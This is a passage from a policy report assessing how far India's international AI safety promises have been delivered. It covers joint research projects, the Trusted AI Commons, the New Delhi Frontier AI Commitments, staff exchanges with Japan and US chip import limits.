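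The link most directly concerned with responsible AI is a 2024 award for visits between IIT Madras and the University of Hull. Balaraman Ravindran, of the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, shares it with Koorosh Aslansefat and Bhupesh Mishra at Hull. The award's title refers to "ongoing collaborative responsible AI projects", so the two groups were already working together. The title doesn't specify what the projects study, which could range from ethics guidelines to tests for hidden faults in a model.

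Johns reports that Imperial academics alone wrote 2,150 publications with colleagues at 468 Indian institutions between 2020 and 2025, across all fields. With so many joint papers, a few on AI safety would be weak evidence that a government had kept its promise.

### Research with Japan, the EU and other partners

The three Japanese memoranda of July 2026 cover language models for scientific reasoning, a partnership between two companies, and support for developers. It is unclear whether work has begun under any of them. Five months had passed by early December, less time than the British and Indian agencies allowed in 2024 to run a call and choose the winners. The memoranda remain at the second step of the delivery scale, where responsible bodies have been named. The ministries could reach the fourth step quickly by holding one of their planned webinars. The research institutes would need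 to produce a joint paper, model or dataset to reach the fifth.

None of the three has AI safety as its stated purpose. A model for scientific reasoning still needs testing, because a scientist could waste months on a plausible but false answer. If the research institutes published a benchmark measuring how often their model makes such mistakes, it would also be useful for safety.

The EU has come closer to funding safety research with India. India's science ministries advertised a joint call on "Explainable and Robust AI" under Horizon Europe, according to India Science and Technology's *Announcements & Opportunities*. Explainable AI gives people a meaningful explanation of its answers, and robust AI keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to mislead it. The call was for basic research on both, to make AI safe and reliable in real conditions.

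Judging by its reference number, the call belongs to Horizon Europe's programme for 2024, at least a year before the EU and India agreed that their AI offices should cooperate on testing. Indian universities and public laboratories were eligible even though India wasn't associated with Horizon Europe. Association could still make it easier for Indian researchers to join calls that India hasn't specially arranged.

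The call shows that officials in both places considered AI robustness a suitable subject for joint research, but not whether any Indian team won a grant. European consortia often have members from many countries, so an Indian partner could have a central role or a very small one. The list of winning projects would show whether an Indian team took part, and each partner's budget would show how large its role was.

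DST's planned call with the French funder ANR was still unfinished in February 2026, so even a quick start would have left little time for results by December.

Australia and India have gone further and awarded grants. Through the Australia–India Strategic Research Fund, the Indian government announced grants to five Indian organisations for projects in AI and machine learning, biotechnology, electronic waste recycling, low-cost solar power and clean hydrogen, according to Free Press Journal's *5 Indian Institutions Receive Grants Under Australia-India Strategic Research Fund*. Without the AI project's title or plan, it is best to count it as general AI research.

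The count below does not cover the award lists of several other funders that could have paid for safety research with India, including the Indo-US Science and Technology Forum, the Indo-French centre for advanced research, German research funders and the Australia–India grants for cyber and critical technology. The Australian grants are especially relevant because AI security and ethics would fit within a critical technology programme.

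### Anthropic's India lab

On 3 December 2026, the day the British government announced its pilots, Anthropic said it would open an applied AI lab in India. It expects the lab to start work in early 2027 with a small team of local engineers and a few projects, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). The engineers will work with central and state government agencies, research institutions and non-profits.

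Anthropic said the engineers could make public services easier to use, strengthen cyber defences, or help healthcare workers, farmers and teachers in their own languages. Scientific research is another possible subject, judging by the headline of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026).

The lab's engineers will work in Bengaluru and Delhi, where they will apply Anthropic's current Claude models rather than develop new foundation models (the large general models on which other products rely), according to TMTPost's *Anthropic计划在印度设立应用前沿AI实验室，预计2027年初运营* (2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, said Anthropic was starting small so that its engineers could work on hard problems that Indian institutions had chosen.

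The lab builds on Anthropic's existing work with India's National e-Governance Division on public services and with CERT-In on cyber defence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic To Set Up Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026). The November reports that CERT-In had started to work with Anthropic's technology relied on unnamed officials. The article's mention of CERT-In supports those reports, but it doesn't show which models the agency uses or what the agency has found.

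Anthropic also has Indian partners in education. It says that Pratham, a large education charity, uses Claude in its Anytime Testing Machine and chose the company partly because both care about safety. That concern could lead to careful checks of the tool, but it isn't a research programme.

The lab could contribute to AI safety if its engineers measured how their tools fail and published the results. For example, they could build a Telugu-language assistant for farmers. Older models did badly in Telugu in the AI safety institutes' tests, and a wrong answer about pesticide could poison someone. Indian testers would learn things from records of such mistakes in real use that they can't learn from translated questions.

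Others could rely on those results only to a limited extent, because Anthropic would be checking its own models. An Indian university working with the lab could provide a more independent check if it chose the questions, kept the data and had the right to publish bad results. Anthropic hasn't said whether its partners will have those rights.

The lab also isn't evidence that any government kept a promise to India, because Anthropic is a private company and no known agreement between India and the United States covers the lab. The Indian government has taken an interest: Indian agencies are among the lab's intended partners, and Cuéllar met S. Krishnan, MeitY's top official, during the visit. So far, the lab is an announced plan with a responsible body but no published budget.

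### How many projects count as safety research

The table sorts the AI projects and programmes by their stated subject. "Safety research" covers work on how AI systems fail or on ways to test and control them. "Trustworthy applications" covers work that uses AI in a particular field with a stated aim of making it responsible, fair or suited to its users. Everything else is "general AI". The table leaves out the telecoms projects from 2024 because their main subject isn't AI.

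| Category | Project or programme | Stated money | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | India–EU call on explainable and robust AI | None identified | Call issued |
| Safety research | Disseqt AI and CRED, testing of AI agents | None stated | Pilot announced |
| Trustworthy applications | India–UK Joint Centre for AI | None stated | Centre announced |
| Trustworthy applications | Imperial and IIT Kanpur, conversational agents for healthcare | None identified | Project selected |
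| Trustworthy applications | IIT Madras and Hull, responsible AI | None identified | Award for visits |
| General AI | India–UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre | £24 million | Company calls still planned in July 2026 |
| General AI | The three other UK–India pilots | None stated | Pilots announced |
| General AI | Imperial's digital mental health project | £5.3 million | Project announced |
| General AI | Imperial and Thapar Institute, air pollution models | None stated | Partnership agreed |
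| General AI | Three Japan–India memoranda | None stated | Memoranda signed |
| General AI | Australia–India award for AI and machine learning | None identified | Award announced |
| General AI | Anthropic's India lab | None stated | Opening planned for early 2027 |

There are sixteen entries if each pilot and memorandum is counted separately, and two of them are about safety. Those two are among the least certain. One is a call for proposals whose Indian winners, if any, have not been identified, and the other is a company trial that had only just been announced. None of the sixteen is known to be a funded project that has already published findings about how AI fails.

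A broader definition that includes the trustworthy applications raises the number to five. Also including the connectivity centre and Anthropic's lab, which both have cybersecurity among their subjects, raises it to seven.

The choice of definition has a much larger effect on the funding total. The two safety entries have no known budget, but including the connectivity centre's telecoms budget would give a total of £24 million for AI safety. An official who wanted to show progress could report that figure without misstating the centre's budget, while a critic could use the strict definition and report zero.

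Two of these sixteen can most reasonably be counted as technical AI safety cooperation, with the IIT Madras and Hull projects as a possible third. A project in any field should count if its researchers set out to learn how an AI system fails or to build a way of finding out. By that test, Imperial's mental health project could count once its team published a study of harmful answers, and a centre with "trustworthy" in its description would not count until it had a project to examine.

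## Shared data, tools and incident information

A joint research project needs a budget and several years, but an institute with the right to publish its existing test questions can share them in an afternoon. Sharing was also the main safety outcome of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. Governments endorsed a Trusted AI Commons, a repository for testing tools, and AI companies promised to publish data on how people use their models.

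### What partners have to settle before they share

Safety institutes, companies and regulators can share four main kinds of material, and each needs different preparation before it crosses a border.

| Material | Legal basis | Format | Host | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Rights to the text, and a lawful way to use any personal data | Prompts with a language, a type of harm and a marking guide | A public site, or a secure one for dangerous subjects | New questions when old ones leak into training data |
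| Evaluation software | A licence, often open-source | Code with instructions | A code repository | Updates when models change |
| Incident reports | Permission to pass on confidential details | An agreed definition of an incident, plus the model and version | A body that companies trust | Corrections and follow-up |
| Usage data | Privacy law and the company's terms with its users | Totals that companies count in the same way | Usually the company itself | Regular new editions |

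Software is the easiest to share. For example, an Indian laboratory can download Singapore's Moonshot toolkit without signing an agreement. Incident reports are the hardest to share, because a company that admits a failure may face lawsuits or reveal weaknesses to attackers.

In October 2026 MeitY's S. Krishnan unveiled a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook covers model training, but a hospital would face similar questions if it let a foreign institute test a diagnostic model on its patients' scans. The hospital would also need an agreement with that institute, which a domestic handbook can't replace.

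### The Trusted AI Commons

Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, described plans for two repositories. One would hold AI applications for sectors such as farming and health. The other, a "Trust Commons", would cover safeguards such as bias mitigation and watermarking of AI-generated content, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. India also proposed a common fund to support them.

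The second plan became the Trusted AI Commons. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy research centre, describes it as an open, federated repository, which normally means that contributors keep their own collections and a central site links them. It is supposed to contain benchmarks, evaluation and auditing tools, red-teaming frameworks, and methods for reducing bias. Any country could use these, but the designers intended them particularly for countries with few resources.

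India hosts a small secretariat for the Commons. An informal steering group is meant to meet twice a year, and volunteers supply the contents. By February 2026, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the arrangement, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the UK, but not the United States. Endorsement doesn't oblige a country to contribute.

The fullest account of progress comes from Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, chaired the working group that designed the Commons. In a June 2026 podcast interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he said that the Commons had not received enough money for development work, so it would begin as a repository that makes other people's tools easier to find. He added that his group had started gathering resources and that the Commons would "be announced soon".

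Four months after the summit, the Commons was not open. No later launch is known, although the IndiaAI Mission could have published a page on its website without press coverage. Until someone finds a working site with a list of contents, it is safest to treat the Commons as a project in preparation.

Foreign organisations have helped look for material for the Commons. On 17 February the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, held a session at the summit with the UK's AI Security Institute, Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral, the online safety group ROOST and the summit's organisers. They gave developers anywhere until 31 March to submit open-source tools for testing and monitoring AI. The submissions were to "inform" the Commons, and selected tools would also appear in the OECD's own catalogue.

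This is one of the few documented cases in which a foreign AI safety institute and an Indian government initiative have worked on the same practical task. The task was modest, and the organisers don't seem to have announced which tools they selected for the Commons. No foreign institute is known to have deposited a tool in it or used one from it. The Global Partnership on AI lists a planned contribution to the Commons among its activities in its council co-chairs' summary (GPAI (2026)).

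The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a useful comparison because it already works. According to the OECD, developers or third parties submit tools, OECD staff vet the entries, and a biannual review keeps them current. New entries were still arriving in November 2026, including TrustEval, an open-source toolkit that generates new test data for each run, which reduces the effect of leaked test questions.

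The Indian repository will add little if it only links to tools like these. Ravindran justifies it by arguing that people building AI for poorer countries lack suitable tests and often don't know what safe behaviour would look like there. Test questions on Indian loan scams or farm advice in Telugu could help, and the OECD has agreed to direct its users to such material.

India may have few tests of its own to contribute to the Commons, judging by the complaint about missing safety benchmarks that Business Standard reported in October. The Commons could still collect tests from elsewhere, possibly from the 15 research institutions that launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. Ravindran, who is involved in that network, said it has the IndiaAI Mission's blessing but no government backing.

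Test sets need continued funding because they go out of date. Ravindran pointed to MLCommons, an organisation that AI companies fund to maintain benchmarks and test suites, as evidence that competitors will pay for shared tests. He also said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were happy to support the Trusted AI Commons. General support costs a company nothing, however, and none of the four is known to have given the Commons money or a tool.

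### The Global AI Impact Commons collects success stories

The summit's other repository, the similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, collects examples of AI that has already helped people such as farmers, students or patients, so that other countries can copy them. NeGD (2026), the Indian government's e-governance division, described it as a repository of use cases and success stories.

Even specialists can conflate Abhishek Singh's planned library of AI applications with the Trusted AI Commons. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026), an essay on Indian diplomacy, moves directly from Singh's plan to the declaration's wording on the Commons, as if they were one platform.

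The declaration describes the Trusted AI Commons and the Impact Commons differently. In the text that the Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, governments "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons but say that the Impact Commons already "provides a practical platform". The difference fits what is known about their progress. Ravindran said in June that the Impact Commons already had several case studies.

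One of the entries is for Adalat AI, an Indian organisation whose software is used in courtrooms. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that each entry follows a standard format with outcomes, partners and measures of impact, and also lists the money, technology and staff a successful rollout needs. They think Adalat AI could work well in African countries that share India's common-law tradition, and some of these countries are already trying it.

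The African pilots don't show that the Impact Commons works, because no one has reported that the courts found the software there. Carnegie India staff wrote the essay, and the think tank contributed to the repository, so they have a reason to think well of it. They nevertheless acknowledge that its main weakness is its need for staff to check new submissions and update old ones, which requires a permanent institution and stable funding.

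A record of a successful rollout doesn't show that a tool is safe. If Adalat AI published how often its software mistranscribed witnesses, and in which languages, the results would belong in the Trusted AI Commons, and courts in other countries could use them to decide what to check. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Impact Commons should include "failure stories" about projects that hurt users or missed their goals. This would make it more like the Trusted AI Commons and would probably be the most useful addition for safety, but organisations seeking their next grant have little reason to submit such stories.

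### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

The third outcome from the summit is a pair of promises by companies. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, names eleven:

- seven foreign companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
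- four Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

Ravindran said two companies declined to sign but did not name them. He also said the organisers kept the commitments "lightweight", which may explain why so many rivals agreed to the same text.

Under the first commitment, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", the companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, which should help governments study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The findings are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.

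Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the two promises "safety commitments". That label fits the first only if safety is defined broadly, as Ravindran defines it. He considers AI taking over work it can't yet do reliably a safety issue, and argues that nobody can make sensible policy on that without measurements. Usage data could also show testers where to look. If many Indians ask a chatbot about medicines in Hindi, for example, testers should give medical questions in Hindi high priority. But totals can show only that people ask, and testers would still have to find out whether the answers are dangerous.

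The second commitment, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is much closer to technical safety work. The companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The Telugu results from the AI safety institutes' joint tests show why this work matters.

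A company could keep this promise with very little effort by translating an English test and reporting the score. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) explains that a health test written for Western users and then translated may leave out questions that Indian patients ask, because tuberculosis is common in India but much rarer in the West. The paper recommends that local experts help design the tests, that evaluators be independent of the companies, and that detailed results be published regularly.

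They also describe a better approach, in which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, built an evaluation suite called Samiksha with help from India's community health workers. The workers told the developers which terms people use when they ask about health and how long they like the answers to be. That knowledge would be worth sharing with a foreign institute that wanted to test the same model.

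Independence is harder to arrange because some companies that give outside researchers special access also choose the researchers. According to The Asia Group, Anthropic was planning at the time of the summit to work on evaluations suited to India with three Indian organisations, Adalat AI, Karya and Digital Green. The independence of this work, like that of the company's planned India lab, depends largely on whether the partners may publish bad results.

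The companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, in which developers describe how they manage risks. This saves them from writing another report, but it may also scatter evidence of delivery across company submissions that don't mention New Delhi, and nobody appears to have compiled those submissions yet.

The companies have until the 2027 summit to meet the first commitment, so it is too early to call it broken. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots, so another edition would not by itself show that the commitment changed anything. A first breakdown for India, or figures from a company that had never published any, would be better evidence. The reported terms of the language commitment include no deadline.

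### Incident reports and the HealthAI network

None of the summit's three platforms is designed to warn people quickly when an AI system fails. The action plan in India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 includes national incident reporting systems and risk frameworks suited to India, according to The Tribune's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*. India would need a national reporting system before it could share incident reports with foreign partners.

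India has also promoted information exchange on cybersecurity. It proposed a Global Cybersecurity Cooperation Portal at the United Nations, and when other delegations had questions, CERT-In gave a detailed presentation on how it would work, as Basu recounts. Such a portal could carry warnings about AI-enabled attacks, but a cybersecurity agency would not be the obvious place to report other AI incidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice.

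India joined HealthAI's Global Regulatory Network in 2025. HealthAI is a non-profit organisation in Geneva that helps countries regulate AI in medicine. Network members are supposed to share safety protocols and monitor how AI performs in clinics. India appears to take part through IndiaAI and a digital health institute of the Indian Council of Medical Research.

Sharing incident information could benefit India considerably. Suppose a hospital in another member country found that a program for reading chest X-rays missed tuberculosis on images from one make of scanner. Indian hospitals might use the same program on far more tuberculosis patients. To act on a warning, they would need the product's name and version, the type of scanner, the number of missed cases and a way to ask questions. They would also need someone with the power to stop the program's use. The two Indian participants don't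 license medical devices, so they would have to bring in the drug and device regulator.

It is unclear whether the network has led to any protocol, alert or registry entry involving India. Some of its work may be confidential, since regulators often discuss suspected faults before confirming them. A published protocol with an Indian co-author, or an Indian product in a shared registry, would be enough to raise the grade.

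India has built a platform that could contribute to such a network. At the February summit, the government launched BODH, which checks AI models against health data while protecting privacy, according to The Asia Group. BODH is a domestic project, but its results could be useful to foreign regulators.

### Platforms that exist and platforms that people use

The delivery scale measures whether a platform has been built and filled. The last row of the table separately assesses whether anyone outside the project has used it.

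| Step | Trusted AI Commons | Global AI Impact Commons | Frontier AI Commitments | HealthAI network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible body named | Yes: a secretariat hosted by India | Yes: the IndiaAI Mission coordinates it | Yes: the signatory companies | Apparently: IndiaAI and a medical research institute |
| Money committed | Not enough for development work | None identified | None identified | Not established |
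| Activity held | Yes: a session and a call for tools | Yes: collection of case studies | Not established | Not established |
| Output published | None identified | Yes: case studies | Usage data due by the 2027 summit | Not established |
| Used by others | None identified | None identified | Not established | Not established |

The Trusted AI Commons reaches the fourth step without having passed the third. This grade is generous, since it rests on one conference session and a call for submissions. But the call was open worldwide and had a deadline, and most of India's safety promises have produced less. The Impact Commons, which has the least to do with safety, scores highest.

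Even a launch of the Trusted AI Commons would be weak evidence of cooperation. The secretariat could fill a website in a week with links to Moonshot and other free tools, and the site would list several foreign institutes that had done nothing new. Download counts would be slightly better evidence. The best evidence would be a published test in which, for example, a Kenyan agency used an Indian set of questions, found a fault in a model and sent its corrections back.

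India's earlier repository gives some reason for caution. During its G20 presidency in 2023, India launched a global repository of digital public infrastructure, which MeitY maintains and other countries can add to. Basu judges the results of India's repositories so far to be "relatively modest", though he notes that they are still works in progress. He adds that listing a good practice doesn't give another country the technology or money to adopt it. Similarly, a health ministry that downloads a free safety benchmark still needs someone who can run it and a model it is allowed to test.

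## Exchange of staff and movement of talent

People usually learn to run safety tests by working with someone more experienced, so staff exchanges could greatly improve India's ability to test AI models. But governments use the word "exchange" for several arrangements, including lending staff, funding research visits and recruiting workers. India's most specific promise of this kind is with Japan, which wants to invite 500 Indian AI professionals by 2030.

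### Secondments, research visits and recruitment

In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed period. For example, an Indian evaluator could spend six months at a foreign AI safety institute, helping to run its tests. The evaluator would see how the institute negotiates with developers and checks its own results, which is hard to learn from published reports. The host would gain someone who can recognise when an answer in Telugu makes no sense. India would have one fewer evaluator for those six months, but the evaluator would return better trained.

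Secondments are probably the most useful form of exchange for joint testing, but they are hard to arrange. The host has to vet visitors before giving them access to an unreleased model, and the home institute needs enough staff to spare someone. Sparing staff is difficult for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which did not yet formally exist in October 2026.

Research fellowships and visits mostly go to students and academics. They build capacity gradually, through joint papers and shared supervision, and they help AI safety only if the fellow or visitor works on it. The 2024 award for visits between IIT Madras and the University of Hull is a small example in responsible AI.

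Recruitment adds a skilled worker to the partner country's labour force. If a Japanese company hired an experienced model tester from an Indian university, Japan's testing capacity would grow at once and India's would shrink, at least for a while. India may benefit later if the worker comes home with new skills or helps former colleagues from abroad, but an ordinary job contract doesn't require either.

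### The goal of 500 AI professionals

Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced the goal in Delhi on 16 January 2026. He told his Indian counterpart, S. Jaishankar, that Japan would invite the 500 "to promote joint research", and Jaishankar welcomed this, according to *Japan-India Relations* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The goal is therefore a Japanese offer, and India did not promise to select or pay for anyone.

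In their July statement, the two prime ministers also supported internships and jobs for Indians in Japanese companies. A Japanese-language summary from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists those jobs separately from the 500 professionals, whom it links to joint research. On that reading, someone a Tokyo company simply hires would not count towards the goal, although the English text could be read to include them. The summary's Japanese term for "professionals" means highly skilled people in general, so doctoral students might also qualify.

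Neither government has publicly assigned the goal to an office. The two foreign ministries are the obvious ones to ask because they jointly oversee a much larger exchange plan, according to People Matters' *India-Japan HR Exchange Plan*. They would need to explain how long a stay must be to count, whether two visits by one person count twice, and whether people who came on existing programmes are included.

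The goal implies about 100 people a year if the deadline is the end of 2030, or 125 a year if it is the start of 2030. No figure for arrivals is known so far. Jaishankar and Motegi met again in Tokyo on 19 November 2026 and agreed to advance cooperation on mobility and AI, but The Sentinel's *EAM S Jaishankar holds strategic dialogue with Japan in Tokyo* (2026), a short news agency report, gives no number. If nobody had arrived by then, Japan would need to invite about 125 people a year until the end of 2030 to meet the goal.

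The goal remains at the first step of the delivery scale because no office is responsible for it and it has no budget of its own. It is also easy to confuse with other Japanese targets, some of which are far larger.

| Figure | Who it covers | Period | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Highly skilled AI professionals from India | January 2026 to 2030 | 100 to 125 |
| About 1,000 | Young researchers at Indian universities, in all sciences | 2026 | About 1,000 |
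| 50,000 | Skilled workers and potential talent from India | Five years from August 2025 | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | People moving in either direction | Five years from August 2025 | 100,000 |

The last two figures come from the action plan that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in August 2025. The Nation's *Japan to pour US$68bn into AI, chips and start-ups in India* reports that about 25,000 skilled Indians had come to Japan for work, study or training in the previous five years, so the plan would double that rate. It also cites a forecast that Japan will be short of 790,000 highly skilled technology workers by 2030. Five hundred people would barely affect that shortage, which is another reason to see the goal as a research scheme.

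### The fellowship programme that could meet the goal

Japan's existing LOTUS programme could supply the 500. Through it, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) brings master's students, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers from Indian universities to Japanese laboratories. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists LOTUS as a channel for exchanges of AI researchers in its January outline of AI cooperation with India, but the outline doesn't mention the 500.

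LOTUS grew from 55 participants in 2024 to 300 in 2025, with about 1,000 planned for 2026, according to Asian Community News' *Japan invites 1,000 Indian PhD scholars, researchers under LOTUS Programme 2026* (2026). The 2026 call drew about 1,600 proposals, of which 21% (roughly 340) were in AI, information and intelligent robotics, according to JST's *Open call for applications* (2026). If these proposals succeeded at the same rate as the rest, the 2026 call would send about 210 people in these fields to Japan.

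If LOTUS participants count, the Japanese government could reach 500 in two and a half years without creating any new places. The total would then be weak evidence of whether the January offer had changed anything. A list of people by programme, subject and length of stay would be much more informative.

Participants in the programme get ¥240,000 (about ₹140,000) a month for living expenses and stay affiliated with their home universities, according to JST's *LOTUS Programme FY2026 Call Overview* (2026). Supervisors in both countries guide the research. The basic grant lasts up to a year, while a new type lasts up to three years and adds research funds.

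On those terms, living expenses for 500 people who each stayed a full year would come to about ₹84 crore, four times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget for safe and trusted AI. The Japanese government could therefore strongly influence what young Indian AI researchers study, even if it never made safety a priority.

Japanese researchers largely control who comes. JST accepts applications only from lead researchers in Japan, not from Indian students or institutions. An Indian professor who wanted to send a student to learn model evaluation would first have to find a Japanese laboratory that works on it. JST also doesn't pay for travel from India. It cites the principle of equal partnership and encourages Indian universities to cover the cost, which could put students at poorer universities at a disadvantage.

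LOTUS has reached at least the fourth step of the delivery scale as a science programme, because Indian researchers have already gone to Japan. JST's published figures don't show how many of them, if any, worked on AI safety. JST had planned to announce the 2026 winners in late August and start support in October, but on 28 August it changed the announcement date (JST, 2026), and its news page listed no results by 6 October.

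### What trade agreements allow

Trade agreements can make it easier for professionals to work abroad temporarily, but they don't create research posts. The trade agreement that India and the UK signed in July 2025 covers business visitors, staff transferred between a company's offices, employees sent to carry out a contract, and some independent professionals, such as yoga instructors, musicians and chefs. A separate social security arrangement lets many temporary workers pay contributions in only one country for up to three years.

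These categories depend mainly on how someone is employed. An AI researcher at an Indian technology company could qualify if the company moved them to its London office or sent them to work for a British client. A university researcher on a fellowship, or a government evaluator on loan to the UK's AI Security Institute, would fit less easily and probably need an ordinary visa. The agreement can cover AI research that companies do as part of their business, but it doesn't fund or organise research exchanges.

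India's commitments to Japan are more explicit. According to a comparison by Japan's Ministry of Finance (2026), India admits independent professionals from Japan for up to a year, extendable to three years, and lists research and development among the eligible fields. A Japanese safety researcher could therefore have a clear legal route to India, but would still need an Indian laboratory to work with. Japan's list for Indian professionals includes engineers.

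### Secondments and scientific meetings

India's agreements with its partners contain little about lending evaluators. The closest provisions are for planned exchanges with France, which include officials, and planned exchanges of supercomputing researchers with the EU. An official could use either provision to propose a secondment to a safety institute, although neither calls for one.

It is unclear whether an Indian body has ever lent an evaluator to a foreign AI safety or security institute, or whether such an institute has trained Indian staff. Either could easily go unnoticed, because an institute has little reason to announce a single visitor's stay of a few months. Evidence is most likely to appear in staff biographies, annual reports and the acknowledgements in test reports.

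Meetings are easier to trace than staff exchanges, but they count as contact, not exchange. Singapore held the first International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety in 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information reports in *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the event brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries and led to the Singapore Consensus, a published list of research priorities. The ministry doesn't name the countries, so its account doesn't show whether Indians took part.

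At the New Delhi summit, Singapore presented plans for a second edition later in 2026, with a focus on AI agents. Indian researchers could learn a lot there about how others test agents, and might meet a future host. But attending a conference doesn't mean running tests with the other participants. Evidence of exchange would be an Indian researcher later spending several months in a Singaporean laboratory, or a Singaporean researcher doing the same in India.

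At the India–Japan dialogue in April 2026, officials "explored avenues" for moving AI talent, according to News On AIR (2026). They were apparently still looking for ways to do it three months after Motegi's announcement.

### Whether India loses the people who leave

Japan's own plans lend some support to the worry that exchanges drain Indian talent. JST says in its announcement of the 2025 winners, *インド若手科学頭脳循環プログラム（LOTUS プログラム） 2025 年度公募における交流計画の採択について* (2025), that it wants talented young Indians to settle and build careers in Japan, and notes that countries around the world are competing for them. It has also published an interview with a 2024 participant who went from IIT Bombay to a job at Fujitsu. The move benefited the participant and Fujitsu, but an Indian laboratory may have lost a researcher.

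The Week describes a memorandum under which India would gain access to a Japanese supercomputer and, in return, help ease Japan's shortage of software talent. Indians who stay in Japan would then be part of India's side of the exchange.

JST's announcement also contains evidence for the opposite view. The Japanese name of LOTUS refers to "brain circulation", and the 300 plans JST chose in 2025 involved 77 Indian institutions and 56 Japanese ones. Participants keep their affiliation and have a supervisor in India, so many have a reason to stay in touch and a place to return to. India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, welcomed the programme, saying that Japanese technology and Indian talent complement each other, according to New Kerala's *India & Japan Mark 40 Years of S&T Partnership*.

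Others argue that India has people to spare. The country produces about 1.5 million engineering graduates a year, many of whom struggle to find stable work, according to Hiru News' *Japan India vow cooperation on security and the economy*. That is a good argument for letting young engineers work abroad, but a weaker one for the 500, because highly skilled AI researchers are the graduates least likely to be unemployed.

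Sahdev (2026), in *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*, puts India's AI-skilled workforce at more than two million and sees trading talent for computing as a bet that India can make itself indispensable to its partners. Japan's goal of 500 people is about 0.025% of that workforce. JST also counts about 500,000 Indians studying abroad, so the goal would add very little to the number who already leave.

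These totals are less reassuring for AI safety because the field is much smaller. If India had only a few dozen people who could design a serious test of a frontier model, losing ten of them would matter far more than losing ten web developers. For the same reason, ten people returning from a good foreign laboratory could make a large difference.

The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how many people return and what they do afterwards, and there is too little evidence to settle either question. JST plans a follow-up survey five years after each project ends, which for the 2026 group means around 2032, after the deadline for the 500. Until then, the Indian universities involved could, with little effort, publish where their former participants work.

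India can also encourage researchers to return from abroad. A researcher who has spent a year testing models in Tokyo is more likely to continue that work in India if a university or the safety institute can offer a post, access to models and enough computing power to test them.

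## Access to chips and computing power

Most of India's promises on AI safety have stayed at the first or second step of the delivery scale. Compute is a useful comparison because several partners were keen to discuss it and India now has much more of it. Nachiappan's *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* reports that by February 2026 the IndiaAI Mission could draw on about 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. If India got those chips through foreign agreements, governments can keep their promises in a field they care about. The agreements may have done as little for compute as for safety if India would have bought the chips anyway.

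### Why India needs foreign chips

The Mission's suppliers offer chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). All five companies are American, and India makes no comparable chips. In early 2025, MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* described India as years behind the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and cited the technology and capital that GPU manufacturing requires.

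By August 2026 the Indian government had approved 12 semiconductor manufacturing projects, and three had started commercial production, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). But most chip factories make much simpler products than AI processors, so India will probably keep importing GPUs for years. This dependence gives the US government a lot of influence, because it can require a licence to ship American-designed chips to India.

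### The import cap that the US withdrew

The US nearly limited India's imports of AI chips in 2025. That January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. It would have let eighteen close allies buy chips fairly freely and blocked almost all sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. India was in the middle group with most of the world, and each country in it would have faced a cap.

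The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, runs at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. India's basic allowance was a total of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. MP-IDSA noted that the allowance equals about 25,000 H100s at Nvidia's higher advertised speed, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the data. Other analysts, including the American think tank RAND, used the lower speed.

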